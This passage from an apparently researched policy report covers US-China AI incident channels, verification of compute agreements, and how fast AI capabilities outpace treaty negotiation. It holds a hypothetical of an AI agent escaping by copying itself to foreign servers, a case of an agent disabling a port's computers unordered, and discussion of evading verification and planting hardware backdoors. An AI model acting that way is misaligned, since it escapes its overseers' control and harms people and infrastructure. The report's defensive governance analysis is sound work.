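| Verification mechanisms: ways to check claims about AI | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable, if the claims contain nothing new to either side | Possibly, about chips or data-centre security | A partner could plant a flaw and later fake compliance |
| Protocols: written procedures and standards | Unlikely | Very little | Little, if the text stays general | Not directly, though states may bend standards in their own favour |
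| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | Possibly, but not by much | Possibly, though a shared system makes this easier to notice | Possibly, if it builds on national systems | Yes, through misuse or backdoors |
| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Not directly | Yes, if partners share ways to draw out dangerous abilities | Yes for cyberattacks, little for bias | Yes, if joint tests require access to models |

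They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification mechanisms and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against cooperating on the latter two. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification can be limited to agreed facts, as under the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. They suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find faults, to guard against planted flaws.

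Evaluations are harder to share because a good testing technique can also improve a model. Telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, so the instruction is useful to both testers and developers. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals focus on less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. That would be difficult for the United States and China because they disagree about what counts as false, as the evaluation of DeepSeek showed. Both fear cyberattacks, so they could agree more easily on tests related to those, but such tests expose the most secrets.

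The comparison covers only the risks of joint work, not its benefits, so a low-risk area isn't necessarily a useful one. But the protocols category includes thresholds for unacceptable risk and a common definition of an AI incident, both of which a commitment needs. Drafting the rules of an incident channel should therefore be among the safer tasks. Running the channel is riskier, because a useful warning must contain information the other side doesn't have.

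### Designing the incident channel

Each of the September lists describes the US-China channel in one sentence. Treasury Secretary Bessent had proposed a mechanism for incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky, but the published sentences mention only "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", with no minimum severity. Bessent presented the mechanism as a means of communication rather than a treaty, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). By mid-November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel, what they should report or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

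The most detailed plan comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing body that would write shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry.

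Definitions come first because a lack of shared terms had already held back unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, according to the American think tank Brookings (2025). A case from 2026 shows how much depends on the wording of "incident". Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN story about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

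No AI system had escaped or attacked anything, so a definition limited to runaway agents and cyberattacks would exclude this case. A broader definition could cover any event that puts the other country's networks, forces or citizens at risk because an AI system acted without authorisation or people acted on its false output. That definition would include the ship. But the Pentagon would be reluctant to tell Beijing how its analysts use chatbots, so the two governments might leave such near misses for a later meeting.

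They also have to settle who decides whether an event is serious enough to require a warning. According to Huxiu, this was still undecided in late September, and China wanted to prevent one side from setting the threshold alone. If the sender decides, it can dismiss embarrassing events as minor, but a recipient that can demand a report on anything can use those demands to seek out secrets. A short list of events that always require a warning would help, along with a right to ask about others. The government asked would have to reply by a deadline, even if only to say that it doesn't know yet.

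In many cases, though, a company will learn of an incident before its government does. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) compares the channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow set up under a 1987 agreement to exchange notices around the clock. Those notices concern the governments' own weapons, whereas private companies build frontier AI, and some recent break-ins became known only because companies reported them. A California law gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state office. Washington can't pass on a report within an hour if the developer takes two weeks to file it, so an effective channel would also require new domestic rules.

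The new channel also needs people ready to answer it at any hour. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Each side needs duty officers, rather than the trade and finance officials who negotiated the channel, to take the calls. They must be able to understand a technical message and wake someone with authority over the armed forces. Godek and Elmgren would use existing defence lines for military AI in the physical world, but at first nobody may know whether an incident is military. It would be safer for one desk on each side to take every first call.

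American and Chinese experts have warned that an AI system interfering with nuclear command could leave leaders only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). An investigation can take weeks, so the first message between the governments should be short and go out before anyone knows the cause.

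The sender of a warning could withhold the model's weights, the design of its safeguards and how the sender found the problem, but it should have to share the addresses the system is using and how to stop it. An unrepaired flaw in widely used software is the hardest case, because describing it would help the other side defend itself but would also help its hackers attack others. The Carnegie Endowment recommends that the US government work closely with developers so that talks with China don't give away company or security secrets, and the same advice makes sense for warnings.

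Take the earlier example of an agent that copies itself from a Californian data centre to rented servers in Shenzhen. Under a channel of this kind, the day might go as follows:

1. At 9:00 the developer discovers the escape, and by 10:00 it has told the US government.
2. By 11:00 the American desk has told the Chinese desk that an experimental agent is loose, that nobody sent it, and which servers it is using.
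3. The Chinese desk acknowledges the message, gets the hosting company to disconnect the servers, and asks whether there are other copies.
4. Washington replies within six hours and sends a written account within three days.
5. Experts from both countries go through the case at their next regular meeting.

The rules should state that sending a warning does not admit legal fault. Otherwise, lawyers will delay warnings. A government could also abuse the channel by reporting a deliberate attack as an accident. Requiring the sender to help stop the agent makes this less attractive, since an attacker would have to help disable its own weapon.

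### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

The 1963 memorandum on the Washington-Moscow hotline required each government only to keep its end of a teleprinter link working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Neither had to send anything. Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that US aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Two days later, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop fighting.

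The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement went further and regulated conduct. American and Soviet warships had been steering at each other to force the other side to turn away, and several had collided. The agreement barred captains from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's passing ships in mock attacks, and from shining searchlights at their bridges. The navies gave notice, usually three to five days ahead, of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft, and their officers met every year to discuss incidents. Dangerous encounters became less common but didn't end. In 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships in the Black Sea after the Americans entered waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

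The naval agreement dealt with incidents that both crews could usually see, whereas an AI agent could break into a network without the victim noticing for months. The hotline could let each leader decide whether to write, because a war or a fleet movement was hard to miss. An AI channel needs a duty to warn, because a state that isn't warned may not know there is anything to ask about.

Godek and Elmgren take their model from a closer precedent, the US-China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. They see it as evidence that the two countries can sustain regular, narrow talks that are useful to both, but its record is mixed. It provided for meetings but, unlike the 1972 agreement, contained no rules of conduct, and it did little to help when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. China cancelled the meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the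 speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. The AI channel's emergency desk should therefore be separate from the regular meetings, so that it stays open if one side cancels them.

### Promises too vague to break

In September 2015, US President Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. To show a breach, American investigators had to trace a theft to China and show both that the government knew about it and what it wanted the files for. Such hacking seems to have declined for a while, so the promise may have had some effect. But when a senior official at the US National Security Agency said in 2018 that China was breaking the promise, Beijing denied it.

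The reported understanding that humans should be involved in major military decisions is much vaguer, so a government could claim to have kept it in all three of these cases. If an AI system proposes 300 targets and a colonel approves the whole list in ten minutes, or two seconds per target, the other side could say that a machine made the decisions, but the colonel's government could truthfully reply that a human was involved. If a general orders an operation on Monday and drones choose their own targets until Friday, the general's government could cite one of Bessent's versions, reported by AsiaOne, in which no major operation should be "launched" without a human, because a human did launch this one. If an AI agent shuts down a port's computers without any human order, its government could say that the operation wasn't major.

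Governments sometimes choose vague wording because they can't agree on exact terms or want to keep their options open. Vague wording can still work if they have a forum for settling disputes. The Incidents at Sea agreement didn't set a minimum distance between ships, but officers could use their annual meetings to argue about what counted as too close. Neither party to the understanding on military AI has announced a comparable forum.

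A version specific enough for a government to break might read: "Before any AI-assisted strike on the other party's territory, ships or aircraft, an officer with the power to cancel the strike must review the evidence for that target and approve the strike. Defences against incoming missiles are exempt. Each party keeps a record of every approval." Spending two seconds on each target, as the colonel did, would breach this rule, and so would letting the drones choose their own targets for a week. The port case would need a separate rule on cyberattacks. Either army might refuse these terms because they would slow it down and the records would reveal how it chooses targets. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance, though after a mistaken strike the victim could at least ask to see the record.

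A narrower promise may be easier to accept. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* includes proposals for a red line around nuclear systems and human control over "consequential" cyberattacks. "Consequential" is as open to argument as "major". A ban on sending AI agents into the other side's nuclear command networks is much clearer, because an agent found inside one would be a breach however little damage it had done.

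## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

To check that a rival is keeping an agreement, a government has to see into places where the rival keeps other secrets. An inspector looking for a forbidden training run might also learn how the host builds its models, what military work shares the same chips, and which part of the building a saboteur should attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem is the main reason states so rarely limit their weapons.

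### The trade-off between openness and security

In their model, one state can arm in secret, while another watches and can respond by arming too or by attacking. A deal spares both of them the cost of a conflict or an arms race. Call that saving S, which is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. In each round, secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth W more to the cheat than getting caught. If the attempt hasn't yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. With δ again as the weight on the next round, the first state keeps the deal if

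δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλW − k

The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With made-up values of S = 2, W = 12, k = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, the watching state must be able to detect secret arming about 50% of the time if arming has a 10% chance of success per round, and 82% of the time if the chance is 15%. So the faster a weapon can be built, the closer the monitoring has to be. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

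Inspections must also not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking or out-arming its partner than by complying with the deal. More openness makes compliance easier to check, but it can reveal too much.

If satellites and spies already provide enough information to check compliance, the two states can agree without inspections. If not, they can agree to inspections that would reveal little else, and if inspections would reveal more, there is no deal.

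Surprisingly, the model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This gives engineers a clear goal of building tools that reveal compliance and nothing else. But arming is pure waste in the model, whereas frontier AI also earns money and helps scientists, so a government might refuse to limit it even if the inspections were perfect.

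### What happened in earlier negotiations

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so a thorough inspection would have shown how to reach him. Saddam had reason to worry, since the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and was supporting his opponents. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that he still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

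The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 needed no inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. A limit on aircraft would have required inspections, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen.

During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but a similar negotiation, SALT I, succeeded once satellites could count missile silos. The missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty were mobile, so satellites weren't enough. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories, so the two sides settled on narrower access. At one Soviet missile plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was banned without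 revealing the design of the permitted ones.

Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger, concluding that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military strength. Vaynman has since argued that political change at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

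These cases are good evidence that secrecy matters, but weaker evidence that it is the main obstacle. Much of the evidence comes from what officials said about the risks of inspection, and an official who dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always cite secrecy. Mikhail Gorbachev also had economic reasons to want a treaty.

### Where AI is visible

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for things that are small, quick to make, similar to civilian goods or close to other secrets. AI has all of these traits. Someone who finds one copy of a model can't tell how many others exist. The same chips can train a chatbot, forecast the weather or plan an air campaign. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma of states that want to curb military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses.

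The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, though some would need major investment. The Initiative also points out that an inspector standing next to a computer learns essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools, so visiting a data centre doesn't help much by itself.

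The hardware is easier to follow. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could track every new chip from these factories to a monitored data centre.

Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has identified the buildings housing only about 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing. That number is a very loose upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, because many of these chips probably belong to small, ordinary owners.

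Large data centres also give off a lot of heat, and satellites can usually recognise the cooling equipment of a site with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which draws some 10 megawatts. Detection is much less reliable for smaller sites. The figure comes from a single public study with a small sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state trying to hide a site would make it harder to find.

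Finally, AI projects need people, whom inspectors could interview. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development, few enough for inspectors to know who they are. This advantage may not last, because AI systems are taking over more of the research and can't be interviewed in the same way. Limits on research itself would also be much harder to check than limits on large training runs, because about half of the innovations behind two well-known models needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop.

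### Six layers of checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what the operator claims and that it follows the rules. They also have to confirm that there is no undeclared work, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. The report proposes six largely independent ways to do this:

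| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they run | Each side has to trust the chip's maker, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, to compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total use, while a separate cluster repeats samples of the work | Unsolved research problems |
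| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepted communications | Hard to prove to anyone else |

Several imperfect layers can add up to a strong check. If each of the six layers had a 40% chance of catching a violation, and they were independent, together they would have a 95% chance. But some layers don't work everywhere. A power meter in a declared data centre, for example, can't detect a hidden one. If only the three layers that rely on people worked for a hidden data centre, the chance of catching a violation there would fall to 78%.

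Chinese and Western researchers have recently started to work on these questions together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) groups the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It treats the three as complementary and stresses that the methods vary in maturity. This section uses that grouping, taking oversight to mean checks by people, proof to mean evidence about a particular computation, and infrastructure to mean equipment built into chips and data centres.

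### Oversight by people

States could start soonest with on-site inspections. Each state would declare its data centres and register its chips. Inspectors would visit, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the register, and install cameras to check that nobody moved the chips afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey from MIRI, emphasises that physical access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who may read all the code doesn't need a device to infer what it does, but that access also makes inspection the most intrusive kind of check.

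Most of these measures have precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff. It also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, which suggests that states are wary of doing so. US regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

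Whistleblowers could help reveal hidden projects. The US securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project would take a far greater risk than an American accountant who reported to the regulator, and Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Beijing would probably see such an offer as an attempt to recruit spies, so the two governments may find it easier to agree on interviews in which an official from the engineer's own country is present.

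The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that Chinese, American and European rules already make developers report on their own models, but that such reporting doesn't replace outside oversight.

### Proof that a computation happened as declared

A developer could prove what its chips did without publishing its model. The best-known method is to repeat parts of the work:

1. During training, the developer saves regular snapshots of the model, along with the data and settings used between them.
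2. It seals this record, so that it can't change it later.
3. Inspectors choose some of the intervals at random.
4. A computer cluster that both sides trust repeats those intervals and compares the results with the next snapshot.
5. The cluster reports only whether they match.

Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the computation. If 5% of the intervals were false, checking 60 at random would expose at least one false interval about 95% of the time, assuming the comparison was reliable. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors need to allow for small differences without accepting false records.

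The hardest part is securing the cluster in step 4. It would hold the model, the code and the data, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Each side would have to be sure that the other couldn't extract anything from it.

Tests of a finished model raise a similar problem, because the tester doesn't want to reveal the questions and the developer doesn't want to reveal the weights. Confidential computing can help, because a protected part of the chip runs only code that both sides have approved, and neither side can read the other's data. Nvidia's recent chips already have this feature. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have piloted this approach, and a Lawfare article argues that it is good enough to start with.

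That is probably true for a company and a friendly regulator, but it is less convincing between rival states, because the state that hosts the chips can take them apart. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access extracted secret keys from similar protections in Intel and AMD processors. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a determined government.

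Dong, of Tsinghua University, is more optimistic about cryptography in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened while revealing nothing about the model's weights or data. This works well for small computations, but for large ones, producing the proof has so far taken many times more computing than the work itself. It therefore isn't yet practical for certifying a frontier training run.

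### Checks built into chips and data centres

Some equipment could make a forbidden training run difficult to carry out. One proposal limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange corrections to its weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of corrections can be around 200 gigabytes. If each group of, say, 128 chips had fast internal connections but only a slow one to the outside, it couldn't usefully join a large training run. It could still answer users' questions, because a page of text is only a few kilobytes.

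Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising options if states needed a way to check compliance soon. The limit might block legitimate services that handle images or video, and it would become less effective if developers learned to train models with less communication.

A more ambitious idea is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A small secure processor sits beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record what the chip does, control which other chips it communicates with, or require a licence that an international body renews only while the operator complies. Since the rules are in software, the parties could update them without replacing the hardware. If the enclosures were secure enough, inspectors might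 not need to know where every chip was.

But a processor that can switch off a rival's chips is also a potential weapon, and each side would suspect the other of planting a backdoor. China has already raised this concern about ordinary chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, which the company denied. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any action that restricts a chip, and having engineers from both sides vet the devices.

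Other designs try to avoid the need for trusted chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster as evidence for later checks. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* likewise relies on network taps and on controlling where information can go.

### How long the tools would take to develop

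Scher and Thiergart rated dozens of methods for feasibility and development time. These are some of their estimates, from November 2024:

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power use and traffic with a known baseline | High | Under 2 years |
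| Chips that report their own location | High | 2–4 years |
| Repeating parts of declared training runs | Medium | 1–5 years |
| FlexHEG monitoring of what chips do | Medium | 2–5 years |

One version of FlexHEG might take under two years to design and test, and perhaps another year to produce and fit to existing chips. Building the same protections into the AI chips themselves would take three to five years, and the new chips would then need more than a year to replace a large share of the old ones.

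These estimates, now two years old, assumed strong political support that hasn't come, so even the shorter projects may not be finished. The work under way is still small. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network taps and repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A rack holds dozens of chips at most, while a frontier data centre can hold hundreds of thousands. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

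Export control enforcement may fund the development of some verification tools. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. These checks could all be in place within about a year. They could also help monitor an international agreement, though China may not welcome tools that the United States first developed to enforce restrictions against it.

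Better AI could shorten some of these times by helping engineers write and test the software. It could also help attackers find flaws in the devices, and Scher and Thiergart think today's designs would probably not withstand a superintelligent system.

### The timing test

A check that works can still be too slow. An agreement deters cheating only if the other states can detect a violation and respond before the cheater benefits from it. The naval treaties met this condition easily, because a battleship took years to build.

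For AI, suppose that a chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and that a training run uses 40% of this. Then 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. The same arithmetic gives the other times:

| Size of the training run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
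| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |

If inspectors visit every 90 days and take 20 days to analyse what they find, and governments take another 60 days to respond, then in the worst case 170 days pass between a violation and the response. That is fast enough to stop 10,000 chips from reaching 10^26 FLOP, but far too slow for 100,000 chips. To stop the larger cluster, the parties would need continuous monitoring that raised an alarm within days, and a response they had agreed on in advance.

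More efficient training shortens the time available. If the compute needed keeps halving every eight months, 10,000 chips could match today's 290-day run in 145 days after eight months, and in 36 days after two years. The 170-day schedule would be too slow after about six months. Faster chips have the same effect. Spreading training over many sites also weakens the checks, because each site is smaller and harder to find. Proposed ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and the lower ones leave very little time.

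At the same speed, 100,000 chips perform about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for at least 92% of that total. This is hard because honest developers often repeat calculations to save memory, so their chips can do 50% more work than declared.

Some violations achieve their purpose almost at once. A developer can publish a model's weights in minutes, and nobody can recall them. No inspection schedule could catch this in time, so any check on compliance with a rule against releasing dangerous models has to happen before the release.

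### A treaty without checks and a rehearsal for one

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned a class of weapons but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the treaty and then expanded its secret weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme about 15 years after the expansion began, and only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

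In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that the inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it thought the protocol failed both requirements. States could easily raise the same objection to AI inspections, because models, like microbes, are easy to copy and have many legitimate uses. But a large training run needs far more equipment than a biological laboratory does, so inspectors would have more to look for.

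The other precedent is more encouraging. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty didn't enter into force for 16 years, largely because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. The Americans wanted to place a cable in a hole near the bomb, while the Soviets preferred to measure the shock waves with distant seismometers. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, they tried both methods on one explosion in Nevada and another at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Scientists from each country took their instruments to the other's test site. The two governments signed a new verification protocol in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

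The experiment let each side learn how well the instruments worked, and how much they revealed, before a treaty depended on them. It did not check whether anyone was complying. Amodo names the experiment as a model for AI.

An AI version could use one rack of chips in each country and a model trained on public text, so there would be no valuable weights to steal. The host would run a series of jobs, some training and some answering questions, while visiting engineers used their own taps and meters to tell which was which. Both sides would then publish the engineers' error rates. Measuring a computation is harder than measuring an explosion because a computer's owner can change what it does. Both sides would therefore have to repeat the exercise as chips and software changed.

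Even this rehearsal would involve the trade-off, because American instruments attached to Huawei's newest chips would reveal how well those chips perform, which the US government wants to know. The two sides could avoid this by starting with older chips that both already understand.

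## Negotiating and updating rules as fast as AI changes

The 1974 limit on underground nuclear tests took 16 years to enter into force, but an underground explosion worked the same way in 1990 as it had in 1974. AI models change within months, so a rule about them can go out of date while governments are still negotiating it.

### How long earlier agreements took

| Treaty | First talks or proposal | Final text | In force | Total |
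|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | May 1955 | July 1963 | October 1963 | 8 years 5 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | June 1968 | March 1970 | 11 years 5 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | 17 years 1 month |

The Partial Test Ban Treaty stopped the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space or under water. Official talks began in 1955, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), and stalled for years over inspections, which the Soviet Union regarded as spying. In Moscow in July 1963, the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, which would have required inspections, and agreed on a text in 10 days, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test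 Ban Treaty* gives 12 days. The treaty took effect on 10 October, 87 days after the Moscow talks opened.

How long these treaties took depends on where one starts counting. Ireland proposed a non-proliferation treaty in 1958, but the United States presented its first full draft only in August 1965, and the process took another four and a half years. Some of the delay also came after signature. Collecting the 65 ratifications that the Chemical Weapons Convention needed took almost four years.

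A bilateral agreement requires only two countries to agree. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) opened in November 1969, and the resulting limits on missile launchers took effect in October 1972. Three years is therefore a reasonable guess for how long a US-China limit on AI would take to negotiate in the ordinary way, though the tools for checking compliance might take longer to develop.

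### How fast AI is changing

The best-known measure of AI's pace comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software and cybersecurity, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can work alone.

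In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. If the doubling time is d and a negotiation lasts t, the horizon grows during the negotiation by a factor of

2^(t/d)

With a doubling time of four months, a three-year negotiation lasts nine doublings, and 2^9 is 512.

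| Doubling time | Growth in six months | In one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.9 times | 3.6 times | 48 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 512 times |
| 89 days | 4.1 times | 17 times | about 5,000 times |

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks and found that METR's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But over three years, growth is 290-fold if the doubling time is 10% longer than four months and 1,024-fold if it is 10% shorter. Over the 11 years of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a four-month doubling time gives a factor of around 20 billion, so 11 years is too far to extrapolate the trend.

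Growth of 512 times also doesn't mean that a model is 512 times as capable or dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of the METR trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times Google's.

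The newest results are mixed. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgment. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

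For a treaty on hacking, the closest measure of how fast AI is changing is probably *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024; its earlier estimate was every 8 months. Two later models exceeded both trends.

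A compute ceiling would go out of date more slowly, but still too fast. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a ceiling agreed on the first day of a three-year negotiation would be about 23 times too high by the time it took effect.

Negotiators can also use the formula to estimate how long a test will stay useful. If a test works until abilities have grown by a factor of k, it lasts d × log₂(k), where d is the doubling time. At a four-month doubling time, a test that can tolerate eightfold growth lasts a year. An agreement that takes three years to negotiate can't include such a test unless it also provides a quick way to replace it.

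### Why governments hold out for better terms

Even governments that all want an agreement may take years to reach one because they disagree about its terms, as Fearon (1998) explains in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. The games discussed earlier have only one way for both sides to hold back, but in practice there are many. A compute limit could be high or low, cover military projects or exempt them, and start next month or in two years. Two governments may prefer any of these versions to no deal and still disagree about which is best. They therefore have to bargain over the terms before they face the problem of enforcing them.

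Political scientists had long argued from repeated games that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Fearon pointed out that this expectation makes agreements easier to enforce but harder to negotiate. The longer an agreement will last, the more each side gains from better terms, and the longer it is willing to hold out for them.

For example, suppose a deal is worth 2 a year to a government on its rival's terms, 3 a year on its own terms, and 0 until it is signed. The government can sign now on the rival's terms, or refuse for a year and hope the rival gives in. If the rival doesn't, the government accepts the rival's terms at the end of that year. By refusing, the government loses 2, the first year's benefit. If there is an even chance that the rival gives in, it also gains an expected 0.5 for every later year that the deal lasts. Refusing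 is therefore better if the deal would last more than four years after the delay. The rival can make the same calculation, so both may refuse.

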